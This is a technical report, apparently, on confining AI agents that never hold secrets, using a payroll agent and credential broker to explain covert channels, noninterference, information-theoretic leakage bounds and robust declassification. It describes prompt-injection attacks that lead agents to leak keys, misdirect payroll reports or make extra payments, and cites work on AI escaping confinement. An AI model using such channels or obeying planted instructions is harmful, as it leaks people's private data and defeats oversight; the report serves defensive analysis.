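# Confining an AI agent that acts in the world but never sees the secrets

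## The confinement problem and the agent that holds no secrets

In computer security, confinement means preventing a program from passing information to anyone who has no right to it. The problem got its name in a 1973 note about programs on shared computers, and AI agents raise it in a new form. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and continues. Many developers now build agents so that passwords, keys and private records never enter the text the model reads, though the agent still sends requests, runs code and writes messages. The question is whether hiding a secret from the agent keeps the secret from leaking.

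Suppose a company has a coding agent working on its payroll software. To test a fix, the agent has to send requests to an online payment service, which accepts only requests that carry the company's secret key. The agent has only a placeholder, a harmless string used in place of the key. It may also query the payroll table for counts and totals, such as the number of people in a department or the department's total pay for March, but it may not read the rows, which list names and salaries. In this report, a secret is any value or fact that a given observer is not permitted to learn, so the key and the salaries are both secrets. A secret can be as long as a cryptographic key or as short as the answer to a yes-or-no question about someone's health.

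The model's context is all the text and data it has as input when it chooses its next action, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far. To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that software outside the model carries out. The result joins the context before the next turn of the loop. Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. A trusted program called a credential broker runs outside the sandbox. It replaces the placeholder key in the agent's request with the real one and sends the request on.

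Developers add this machinery because a key of this kind works for whoever holds it, so an agent that holds one can both use it and reveal it, as Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal*. A single sentence planted in a web page may be enough to make the agent reveal the key, if the model follows it as an instruction. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts the broker in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to a local address, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the broker, within any limits it sets on destinations, rates and sizes, but never gets the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a trusted gateway that fills in the placeholder only after authorising the call, so a call that bypasses the gateway contains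 the placeholder instead of the secret. Commercial products work in broadly similar ways, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that the handling of secrets across agent software was still ad hoc.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test in which the arrangement worked as designed. Code inside a sandbox sent a request to GitHub, the code-hosting service, without a credential, and the request succeeded because the vault outside supplied one. The testers then searched 20 environment variables in the sandbox, 12 file paths where credentials often sit, and the request object as the calling code saw it. They found no key, and all 16 of their probes came out as they expected. This is good evidence that the key was not in the sandbox, but it doesn't show what information the replies gave away. GitHub's reply to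 the successful request, for example, included the identity of the account, so the code could find out whose key it was without ever holding it.

### Lampson's customer, service and owner

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and that needs the data to do its work. The service's owner wants to be paid but must not learn the data. Lampson assumed that ordinary access control already worked, so the service could read only what the customer gave it, and asked what could still go wrong. The service might do its job badly, but then the customer at least has the wrong answers and can complain. It might also leak the data, usually without any sign that it has done so.

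His list of leaks starts from zero. A service with memory can keep the data and hand it over when its owner next calls, so Lampson required a confined program to forget everything between calls. Six further examples follow:

1. The service writes the data into a permanent file in its owner's directory.
2. It writes a temporary file and lets the owner read it before the job ends.
3. It sends a message to a process that the owner controls.
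4. It encodes the data in the bill, which the owner has to receive.
5. It opens and closes files that the owner can also try to open. The system stops one program from reading a file while another writes it, and so the owner learns something from being turned away.
6. It varies how heavily it loads the machine, while another program watches the system slow down and speed up.

The sixth channel is noisy and may be very slow. Lampson observed that, with a suitable code, information would still get through reliably as long as the service had some effect on the machine, however small.

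Lampson sorted these channels into three classes. Storage channels use anything the operating system maintains that the service can write and an outsider can read, such as files, messages, and the file lock in the fifth example. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels, in his narrow sense of the term, are things not intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine.

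The rule of total isolation forbids a confined program to call any other program. This is sufficient for confinement but useless in practice, because even reading a file or taking a turn on the processor involves the operating system. The transitivity rule relaxes this by letting a confined program call another program that is either confined as well or trusted. For Lampson, trusting a program means the customer believes both that it will not leak the data itself and that it will not help a confined program to do so.

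Masking deals with the bill and the load by having the caller, rather than the confined program, determine everything that goes into those channels. For the bill, this works like a purchase order: the vendor publishes prices, the customer works out the sum, and the vendor may refuse the job but may not change the sum. The operating system must then make the program's visible effects match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Lampson admitted that this could take a lot of computing resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead settle for a limit on the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

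The rules depend on knowing what the channels are. Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. He offered his examples, the full range he had been able to think of, as what he called a plausibility argument. The rules are sound for the channels they cover, but the list of channels may be incomplete.

Two years later Steven Lipner considered how much efficiency a system would lose by closing each kind of channel. Hook's 2007 lecture slides, *Confinement*, quote his conclusion that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Purdue University's lecture slides, *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, give the reasoning. Access rules can close storage channels by stopping data from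 flowing to less protected places. Identifying every object that can hold data is hard, but people can do it. Timing is harder to control, because each program would have to see a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and even then users have a sense of time from outside the system. Lipner acknowledged that closing the covert channel might be impossible where programs share physical resources.

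A recollection on the Multicians website about Multics, an early time-sharing system, shows where the penalty comes from. If what one process does can affect whether another has to wait, the wait is a channel, so any resource that programs share dynamically is a channel. Closing the processor channel would mean assigning time slots in advance, whether or not programs had work to do in them, which would give up the sharing that the system was built for.

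### Covert channels and side channels

Work written after about 1980 uses "covert" differently from Lampson. In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer used it for any channel that runs through things not normally regarded as data containers, such as file locks and the passing of time, and warned in a footnote that this was not Lampson's definition. Kemmerer described two kinds of covert channel, storage and timing. A storage channel requires that the sender and receiver have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, that the sender can change it, and that the receiver can detect the change. A timing channel requires that the sender can alter how long the receiver waits and that the receiver has a clock. Both also need a way to start the exchange and keep it in order. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's security criteria known as the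 Orange Book, made the same division and defined a covert channel as one that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists came to classify Lampson's legitimate channels as information hiding rather than as covert channels, because the two parties are allowed to communicate but hide extra information in their messages. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate storage channels from timing channels, and cited a channel through the position of a disk arm that had been described as a timing channel with a storage exploitation. The distinction is still good enough to work with. In a storage channel, the receiver learns from what it observes, such as a value, an error message or a refusal, while in a timing channel it learns from when something happens.

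In a covert channel, someone leaks information deliberately, while a side channel leaks it by accident, according to the chapter *Side Channels* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is narrower. It covers an attacker who infers a secret from a program's running time or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption. The broader sense is more useful for agents, because much of what leaks does so through the content of ordinary replies. A payroll database has a side channel if it takes longer to answer when a salary exists, or words its refusals differently, even though nobody is deliberately sending the information.

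### When the program does not hold the data

Lampson's service has the data from the start, because it cannot work without them. Every one of his rules is about stopping them on the way out. The payroll agent begins with neither the key nor the salaries, and this is a real advantage, since no bug and no planted instruction can make a program recite a string it never received. But the agent still acts on systems that do hold the secrets, and gets answers back. Three routes remain:

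1. Information about the secret reaches the agent through the replies to its requests.
2. The agent passes on what it has learned.
3. The agent's request makes a trusted component that holds the secret disclose it directly.

The first route, which has no counterpart in Lampson's note, carries secrets inward to the agent. A database may block queries for any individual's salary but still answer questions about totals. Subtracting the totals for two groups that differ by one person then gives that person's salary. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of language-model interfaces to databases, lists this among several kinds of inference in which harmless-looking answers together reveal a protected value. The agent doesn't have to be trying to learn a secret. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which audits what agents collect as well as what they say, includes a case in which a customer-service agent must report a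 shopper's loyalty points and the overall status of her deliveries.

The agent also retrieves her itemised purchases, which the task does not require. They include prenatal vitamins, maternity clothes and baby furniture, but no record contains the word "pregnant". *PrivacyPeek* therefore scores separately whether the agent acquired evidence outside its task and whether it then stated the conclusion, in its answer or when questioned afterwards.

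The systems that answer the agent may leak secrets even when they work correctly. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, and notes that a few need no planted program, for instance when the secret is how busy some part of the system is. Closing the first route completely would require the replies to be the same whatever the secret was, a property called noninterference. That requirement conflicts with the purpose of a payroll table, which is to give answers that depend on the payroll data.

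Lampson's analysis applies to the second route with little change. The agent now has something to leak, and its messages, its code and its later tool calls are all legitimate channels in his sense. Masking, his remedy for the bill, is hard to apply here because nobody can work out a coding agent's repair beforehand the way a customer can work out a bill from a price list. A reviewer can check that the repair is plausible, but many different repairs would pass, and the choice among them can carry information.

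Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that capacity limits are less reassuring here than they used to be. Unlike an ordinary program, a sender that can reason about its receiver has a reason to leak the most damaging part of a record. Common knowledge may already settle which fact is worth sending, so the channel has to carry only the answer. One bit is enough to reveal whether an employee has a particular diagnosis. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and it applies only under certain conditions. If the harm lies in losing a whole payroll table, a tight capacity limit still protects the table. The paper also assumes that the sender holds the confidential data from the outset, whereas for the payroll agent the first question is how much of that data reached it.

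The third route lets the agent leak a secret without learning it. Suppose the agent asks the payroll system to send its monthly report to an address outside the company, and the system does. The salaries have leaked, though the agent's context contains only a confirmation. The key could leak the same way if the broker attached it to a request for the wrong recipient. Besides keeping the secret, the broker must therefore refuse to help the agent leak it, which is the neglected second part of Lampson's idea of trust. This is why *Caging the Agents* uses lists of permitted destinations and *aiAuthZ* requires authorisation before substitution. Hiding the key from the agent does not block this route, because the leak goes through the broker, which needs the key.

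Earlier writers on confining AI also considered what information the system receives, but their aim was to prevent its escape. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered keeping an advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that this ideal was unattainable because observing the system lets information out. He added that one must also "prevent information from leaking in", because a system that knew enough about people could persuade them to release it. He still thought the approach worth using with early systems. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated the proposal as an AI confinement problem and offered a protocol that might delay harm. Babcock, in slides, credits him with the strictest version, in which people ask the system a few multiple-choice questions and allow it no other output. A payroll agent, by contrast, already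 works outside such confinement and has a network connection.

### Three meanings of "never sees"

A claim that an agent never sees the secrets can mean at least three things, and the routes matter differently for each.

It can mean that the developers withhold credentials. The agent needs the payment key to work, but it doesn't need to know the long random string that makes up the key. Replies from the payment service may show that the key is valid, which account it belongs to and what it permits, but they reveal almost nothing about the string itself unless something echoes it back. Withholding works well here, and the third route is the main one left. An agent that cannot reveal the key may still be able to misuse it by making a payment.

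It can mean that the developers withhold data values, as with the salaries. Such values are much harder to hide. A salary falls within a narrow range, correlates with rank and department, and counts toward every total the agent may request. The agent's work also depends on answers computed from the hidden values, so the first route stays open as long as the table is useful.

It can also mean that outsiders never see private facts that the agent does see. Suppose the payroll fault affects one employee on medical leave. The agent cannot repair it without knowing about the leave, so that fact is in its context, and the developers want to keep it out of the code comments, the test files and the requests to the payment service. The agent is then in the same position as Lampson's service in 1973, and even a broker that guards the payment key perfectly does not protect the employee.

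## What a mathematical proof of no leakage requires

A proof that a system leaks nothing has to start from a definition of leaking, and one that covers only reading and writing files is too weak. Millen learned this at a meeting about an experimental secure operating system. He had just proved that its kernel, the core program that controls access to the machine, satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which forbids programs from reading data above their clearance or writing data below it. The kernel's designer then explained how a program with high clearance could signal to one with lower clearance by using up the disk quota. The proof was still correct, because the model had no rule about disk quotas.

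Ryan's *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes a smaller leak of the same kind. Someone with low clearance tries to create a file, and the system refuses because a highly classified file already has that name. The refusal reveals that the classified file exists, even though every access rule worked. An agent that cannot open the payroll rows can learn from refusals in the same way.

### Deleting the secret user's inputs

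In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a definition that leaves reading and writing out altogether. They treated the whole system as a machine that takes inputs from its users and shows each user some outputs. Suppose that one user, X, has secret inputs and another, Y, is watching. X is noninterfering with Y if Y would have seen the same outputs had X done nothing. In the notation of Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, the condition is

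Y(w) = Y(w/X) for every input sequence w,

where Y(w) is what Y sees after the inputs w, and w/X is the same sequence with X's inputs deleted. Let X be a payroll clerk and Y the agent:

- X enters a salary, and Y asks how many departments the company has. The answer is 12, with or without X's entry.
- X enters a salary, and Y asks for the company's total pay. Deleting X's entry changes the answer.

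A system that answers only the question about departments satisfies the condition. If it also answers the question about total pay, it fails, because a single history in which the outputs differ violates the condition.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the condition as an experiment by the observer, who lets the machine run, performs one action and looks at the result. The machine is secure if no such experiment can tell the full history from the one with the deletions. Because there are infinitely many histories, testing cannot establish this. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem makes a proof practical by replacing whole histories with single steps. In Rushby's version, the prover sorts the machine's states into groups that look alike to the observer, and then shows three things:

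1. Two states in the same group give the observer the same outputs.
2. The same action takes two states in one group to states that again share a group.
3. An action by the secret user never moves the machine out of its current group.

Induction on the length of the history does the rest.

Nobody can establish noninterference from the log of a single run either, because it is a property of pairs of runs. For instance, the testers who searched a sandbox for a GitHub key would have had to run the code again with another account's key and compare everything the code could see in both runs. The test would have failed as soon as GitHub replied, because the reply identified the account.

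The 1982 definition also rests on three unstated assumptions, listed in Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference*: the machine starts out with nothing sensitive in it, information enters only through commands, and outputs are the only way to get it out. A payroll table violates the first, because the salaries are there before the agent sends its first request. Later versions compare starting states instead of deleting inputs. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic say a program satisfies noninterference if any two starting memories that look the same to the observer lead to runs that look the same too. Ryan adds that the original definition leaves out time and probability and covers only deterministic machines, which always respond to the same inputs in the same way.

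### Entropy, mutual information and the flip machine

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a definition of no leakage for agents has to cover systems that can behave differently each time they run. Under one early definition, an observer learns nothing if what it saw could also have happened with a different secret. *Secure Typed Languages*, notes from a 2019 lecture by Andrew Myers, describes a program that meets this definition but still leaks its secret. The program prints either a secret number or a random number from the same range. Any single output could be random, but someone who runs the program many times will see the secret number far more often than any other. The definition therefore also has to require that the probability of each output stays the same whatever the secret is. Gray (1992) gave definitions of secure information flow for probabilistic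 systems.

Information theory measures how far a system falls short of this. The entropy of a quantity S is the uncertainty about it, in bits, before anyone makes an observation:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the probability that S has the value s and the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about S:

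I(S;Y) = H(S) − H(S|Y),

where H(S|Y) is the uncertainty that remains on average. The measure is symmetric, so it also equals H(Y) − H(Y|S), and it is zero exactly when S and Y are independent. Suppose the lecture's program tosses a fair coin to decide what to print, and the secret is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers. The secret then has an entropy of 6.6 bits, and a single printout reveals about 2.4 of them.

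Millen's 1987 paper connected this measure to noninterference. It divides time into trials, each of which ends when the recipient gets an output. Let X now stand for the secret user's inputs during the trial, V for everyone else's inputs, and Y for the output. The paper proves that if X is noninterfering with Y and independent of V, then I(X;Y) = 0.

By noninterference, deleting the secret inputs X doesn't change the output Y, so Y depends only on V. Since V is independent of X, Y is also independent of X, and their mutual information is zero. This last step fails without the independence condition. If the other users' inputs are correlated with the secret ones, Y can carry information about X through V, even though the machine ignores X.

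Millen used a machine with a single switch to show that the converse of the theorem is false. The switch starts at 0, and each of three users, X, Y and Z, can see its position and flip it. At the end of a trial, the switch is at 1 if the total number of flips was odd and at 0 if it was even. X interferes with Y, because if X flips the switch once and nobody else touches it, Y sees 1, but with X's flip deleted, Y sees 0.

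But suppose the number of flips by the other users is as likely to be odd as even, whatever X does, and Y can't see what Z has done. Then Y sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time, however X behaves, so no information flows from X to Y even though noninterference fails.

Between these extremes the channel is noisy. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that X can achieve by choosing how often to flip the switch. X does best by making odd and even counts equally likely, so that Y sees 0 and 1 equally often and H(Y) = 1. Once X's flips are fixed, the only uncertainty left about the switch is whether the other users flipped it an odd or even number of times. If H(V) is the entropy of that parity, the capacity is 1 − H(V) bits per trial.

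| Probability that the others' flips add up to an even number | H(V) | Capacity in bits per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Y can work out the parity of X's flips correctly nine times in ten, but the capacity is only about half a bit because Y doesn't know which readings are wrong.

Millen called noninterference pessimistic for this reason, since it amounts to assuming that an attacker may know or control everyone else's inputs. That assumption is often sensible. If Z tells Y how many flips it made, the capacity returns to a full bit, although the machine hasn't changed. Encryption works the same way, with Z's flips as the key. Ryan treats an encrypted message as the standard case of a secret that affects what an observer sees without informing the observer, as long as the key stays secret and the cipher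 is strong.

A sender who sees the other users' flips before choosing its own can also cancel them out and send a whole bit. Millen's calculation excludes this by assuming that the users' choices are independent. In *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*, Clark and Hunt discuss earlier work that defined security in terms of users' strategies for this reason, and argue that a simpler model is enough when the program is deterministic. An agent is usually not deterministic, and it chooses each action after seeing the results of the previous ones.

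### When the agent is the only way out

Proving noninterference for a whole agent would require comparing pairs of runs that include the model's choices. *PACE* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, uses probabilistic noninterference as a standard for comparison but doesn't claim to achieve it. One difficulty it cites is that comparing runs requires an adequate model of both, and a tool's code may not show how an agent will choose the tool's inputs. There is a way around this that requires no model of the agent's behaviour.

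Let S be the secret, A everything the agent receives during a run, and O everything outsiders see. Suppose outsiders can learn about S only through the agent. Then for anyone who knows A, S has no further bearing on O. Mathematicians call this a Markov chain and write it S → A → O. The data-processing inequality applies to any such chain:

I(S;O) ≤ I(S;A).

Outsiders learn no more about the secret than the agent did. To prove it, work out the information that A and O together carry about S in two ways:

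I(S;A,O) = I(S;A) + I(S;O|A) = I(S;O) + I(S;A|O).

I(S;O|A) is the information O adds about S once A is known, and the chain makes it zero. So I(S;O) equals I(S;A) minus I(S;A|O), and I(S;A|O) cannot be negative.

If A is independent of S, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and outsiders learn nothing about S. This holds however capable the model is, even if an attacker has full control of it and is trying to leak the secret. This guarantee is a much stronger reason to keep secrets out of an agent's context than any record of good behaviour in tests.

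The independence has to cover everything in A taken together. In the flip machine with fair odds, the final position of the switch and the number of flips by the others are each independent of X's flips, but together they reveal whether X's count was odd or even. Two payroll totals can likewise reveal a salary that neither reveals alone. Disguising the data with a fixed, reversible code does not help either. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the data-processing inequality to show that one-to-one relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged, since neither encoding nor decoding can add information, and so neither can lose any.

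*L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, uses the inequality to limit what a private agent can leak when it does hold secrets. The private agent can read a project's source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a researcher agent, which has network access but can't read the project. If everything the researcher emits depends on the source code only through those questions (a Markov chain), and the whole set of questions is padded to a fixed k bytes, then the researcher can reveal at most k bytes about the code, however many pages it fetches. *L3M*'s permissions express this separation but don't prove that the Markov chain holds, and the runtime does not yet enforce a budget on the questions.

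### Where the premises fail for an agent that acts

The payroll agent builds up A from the replies of systems that hold the secret. Once it has received two totals that differ by one employee, A contains that employee's exact salary. The inequality still holds, but its upper limit is now the full entropy of the salary, so it allows the whole salary to leak. How many bits each reply adds is a question about capacity.

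A designer can ask for a weaker guarantee, that the replies reveal nothing beyond what the company has decided to permit. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define noninterference for agents in a similar way. They compare an attacker's input with a harmless one only when both carry the same permitted information, and require the probability of a violation to be nearly the same for both. They measure leakage as the mutual information between the secret and the agent's response, given the permitted information. The protection this gives depends on what the company permits. By this standard, a payroll system that answers every permitted question about totals leaks nothing, even if an agent then subtracts one total from another to work out a salary.

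Alpay and Alpay also prove a result for strings that a defence removes from the model's input. If no copy of the string remains, the chance that the model outputs it is at most the chance that the model guesses it. That chance is negligible for a long random key, but not for a salary, which a model might well guess. A defence that leaves the string in place and adds a warning has no such bound, because it depends on the model obeying the warning. Their tests use marker strings in place of secrets. They note that a marker in the response proves a leak, but its absence does not prove zero mutual information, because the model could have paraphrased the secret or disclosed something correlated with it.

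An agent can learn about secrets from correlated data it is allowed to see, even when the confinement system works perfectly. Suppose half the employees are in a high pay band and half in a low one. The agent may see job titles but not pay, and nine out of ten people in the high band have a senior title, against one in ten in the low band. The calculation is the same as for the flip machine with a probability of 0.9, so the title reveals 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify an employee's pay band. Noninterference can still hold, because the payroll system never used a salary to produce the title.

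Millen set such correlations aside as uninteresting, which suited his purpose of measuring what the machine added. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, draws a related distinction between a theory of information flow and a theory of information sharing. The distinction does not help an employee whose pay someone has guessed. The premise does hold, or very nearly, for a payment key. Software generates the key at random, so it has no correlation with job titles or old invoices, and only inputs from systems that hold the key need checking. For salaries and diagnoses, the most that anyone can usually prove is that outsiders learn no more than they could have inferred from the permitted data. Experiments can measure how much they could have inferred.

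The argument also fails when a trusted component discloses the secret directly, as when the payroll system sends its monthly report to an outside address at the agent's request. If the confirmation the agent receives has the same wording every month, A is independent of the salaries, so I(S;A) = 0, but O contains every salary. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply because S → A → O doesn't describe this system. The salaries reach the outsider through the payroll system, and the agent only chooses the address. A proof about what the agent knows therefore can't rule out this leak.

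Noninterference would fail if it were applied instead to the whole system, including the payroll software and the credential broker, with the outsider as the observer. Part of that system's purpose is to release secrets. The broker has to send the key to the payment service, and the payroll software has to send the accountant a report, so both interfere with an outsider.

Rushby studied a similar problem in encryption devices, where confidential messages must reach the network, but only through certain trusted parts. He used a version of noninterference in which information may flow from one domain to another only through a named intermediary. This property would be well worth proving for a credential broker because it excludes unknown paths. But as he noted, specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. For example, a rule that salaries may leave only through the payroll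 system is still satisfied if that system mails its report to a thief.

### Robust declassification

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret information. In 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a condition on it, robust declassification: an attacker who can influence a system must not thereby control what it releases, or whether it releases anything. Myers and colleagues illustrate the condition with a program of one line:

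if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. The program violates noninterference by design. If an attacker can change x, they decide whether the release happens. If they can copy another secret into z, the program releases that one instead. If they can do neither, the release is robust. *Secure Typed Languages* gives the example of a password check, which has to reveal whether a guess is right. An attacker who can overwrite the stored password with a different secret can then use the check to test guesses about that secret.

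In Myers and colleagues' version, the formal definition compares four runs, one for each pairing of two attacks, a and a′, with two starting memories that differ in their secrets. If the two memories look the same to the attacker under a, they must also look the same under a′. An attacker who interferes with the system therefore learns no more about its secrets than one who only watches.

This test catches the misdirected payroll report. Let a be an attack that does nothing, so the report goes to the accountant and an outsider sees the same thing whatever the salaries are. Let a′ be a planted instruction that makes the agent supply the outsider's address. The outsider then sees different reports for different salaries, and the condition fails. If the report always goes to an address the company fixed in advance, the condition holds, because no instruction to the agent changes who receives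 it. Plain noninterference, with the accountant as the observer, would forbid even the ordinary report. The data-processing argument, applied to the agent's context, would miss the theft. Robustness allows the ordinary report and forbids the theft, so it suits secrets that leak through a trusted component and never through the agent.

The condition doesn't test whether the information should be released at all. A company that published every salary on the first of each month, whatever anyone did, would be robust. Limits on content are also necessary, but they aren't enough. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, warn that a rule about what a system may release can fail if the attacker chooses which part it releases each time. A rule that allowed a system to release any one salary per request would, after enough requests, reveal the whole table.

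For ordinary programs, a compiler can enforce robustness. Myers and colleagues give checks that allow a declassification only if untrusted data can affect neither the value released nor whether the program reaches the line that releases it. They prove that every program that passes is robust, but the proof ignores what an attacker might learn from timing or from whether the program finishes. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) restates the condition to cover when a release happens as well as what it contains.

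These checks are harder to apply to an agent. The model reads the company's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, so the checks would have to treat everything it writes as untrusted. The agent could then never trigger a release, not even a payment someone had asked it to make. Myers and colleagues had encountered this problem in ordinary programs and relaxed the condition with endorsement, an explicit step in which trusted code accepts untrusted data. The relaxed property, qualified robustness, allows an attacker limited influence over what the system releases.

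Agent designs now include steps of this kind. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026), the model may propose a value such as a file path or a time interval, but the value remains untrusted until trusted code converts it to a standard form and checks it. The code then releases it for one destination field only. *Agent libOS* (2026) limits each release to a single use by one actor, with an exact payload and recipient. It does not claim noninterference, and it cannot control what the recipient does with the data. A planted instruction can still influence which acceptable value the model proposes, and a choice among eight values can carry three bits.

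*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent, which avoids the need to write a separate endorsement for every task. The reference agent follows the same plan, but its model treats untrusted text only as data and never follows instructions in it. Relative robustness has two requirements. First, any sequence of actions that an attacker can cause in the real agent must also be possible for the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs. Second, if the real agent leaks something, runs of the reference agent must reproduce the leak together with the same trusted inputs and actions.

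Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory and the agent follows it, the payment passes the comparison of actions, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her as the payee. If the instruction is to pay Mallory an extra £1,000 and the agent follows it, the comparison fails, because the reference never makes a second payment.

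Reproducing the leak and the actions in the same runs matters because a system can pass separate tests for each and still be open to attack. In Dongol's example, a planted instruction makes a support desk's AI model accept any customer's credential. The system passes the separate tests for leaks and actions but fails the joint test. Proof-checking software has verified all the definitions and theorems, but the mathematical model leaves out side channels and the timing of actions.

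The comparison also does not check whether the plan itself is safe. If the company's plan is to send the payroll report to whatever address the latest email contains, and that address belongs to a thief, both the reference agent and the real agent will send the thief the report, so the real agent passes.

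## How much information a remaining channel can carry

A payroll system that answers questions about pay cannot satisfy noninterference. Some information will get out, so it is useful to ask how much. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) uses a payroll database to show why designers leave covert channels open. The database keeps pay in a secret part and hours worked in a part that is not secret. Each week a program outside the secret part signals the secret part to read the hours, waits for an acknowledgement, and then resets the hours to zero. The acknowledgement always has the same wording, but the secret part controls when to send it, so the delay can carry information.

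Other researchers had proposed a filter that returns an empty reply at once and blocks the real one. This closes the channel, but the program then resets the hours without knowing whether its request arrived. The database keeps old versions for the secret part to read later, but it eventually has to delete them to save space, possibly before they are read, so someone may get the wrong pay. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that many practical systems can never get rid of covert channels entirely.

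### Bits per use and bits per tick

Capacity, the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each symbol, comes in two units. Let X be the symbol sent, Y what the receiver observes, and T the time the symbol takes, in ticks of some clock. Then

capacity per use = max I(X;Y)

capacity per tick = max [ I(X;Y) / E(T) ],

where E(T) is the average time per symbol. If an agent may make only a fixed number of tool calls, capacity per use is the figure to look at. If it may run for as long as it likes, capacity per unit of time matters more.

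When every symbol takes the same time, the bits carried per use and per tick differ only by a constant factor. Suppose a program checks whether a file is free, and the answer, yes or no, always arrives after one tick. Without noise, this storage channel carries 1 bit per use and 1 bit per tick.

In a timing channel, the symbols take different amounts of time. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that takes jobs in turn from two queues. The receiver's job takes one tick if the sender submits nothing and two if the sender submits a job. This is a simplified version of the last channel on Lampson's list, in which one program loads the machine and another detects the slowdown.

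To find the capacity, count the different messages N(t) that fill exactly t ticks. Every message starts either with a short symbol, which leaves t − 1 ticks, or with a long one, which leaves t − 2. So

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

Since N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2, the counts are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, reaching 89 at ten ticks, compared with 1,024 possible messages for the storage channel. After many ticks, the count grows by a nearly constant factor x per tick. Substituting xᵗ for N(t) in the equation gives x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ x, or about 0.694 bits per tick.

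The formula with E(T) gives the same answer and also shows how often the sender should use each symbol. If it sends the short symbol with probability p, a symbol takes 2 − p ticks on average. With p = ½, each symbol carries 1 bit and takes 1.5 ticks, so the rate is 0.667 bits per tick. The rate is highest at p = 0.618, where each symbol carries slightly less information, 0.959 bits, but takes only 1.382 ticks.

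*Noise Effects Upon A Simple Timing Channel* (Moskowitz, 1990) uses the same two delays but has the receiver start a new query only every two ticks, which cuts the capacity to 0.5 bits per tick. Without that restriction, adding a possible delay of three ticks raises the capacity to 0.879 bits per tick. Allowing any whole number of ticks raises it to 1, the same as the storage channel, even though the content of the reply never changes.

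Waiting times vary for reasons unrelated to the sender, which limits how much their timing can carry. Without that variation, the arithmetic above would allow any rate, given a receiver with a fine enough clock. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) calculated the limit for a single server that handles one job at a time, where the sender chooses when to submit jobs and the receiver sees when they finish. For a given average service time, the capacity is lowest when service times are exponential, which means that a job is as likely to finish in the next instant however long it has already taken. Even then, the capacity is about 0.53 bits (1/e nats) per average service time. A service that takes a tenth of a second on average could therefore carry 5.3 bits per second in its timing alone.

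In this worst case for the sender, seeing when each job finishes does not raise the capacity. *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2006) shows that help from other senders does not raise it either, and gives a simpler proof of the original result. Two agents that share one such queue cannot together exceed the limit for one. *Robust decoding for timing channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú) shows that a receiver can reach the same rate without knowing how the service times vary, as long as their statistics are stable. All these results assume that the receiver sees exact finishing times and that nobody else's jobs interfere.

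### A limit for an agent that asks questions

An agent that queries a payroll system is receiving information, and a simple count limits how much it can get. Let S be the secret and R₁ to Rₙ the replies to n questions, and suppose the agent can tell at most k different outcomes apart for each reply. There are then at most kⁿ possible sequences of replies, so

I(S; R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ H(R₁, …, Rₙ) ≤ log₂ kⁿ = n log₂ k.

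The first step holds because the replies cannot carry more information about S than they carry in total. The second holds because entropy is largest when all the sequences are equally likely. The bound still holds if the agent bases each question on earlier replies, since that doesn't increase the number of sequences. It also holds if the agent chooses questions at random, provided the random choices are independent of the secret.

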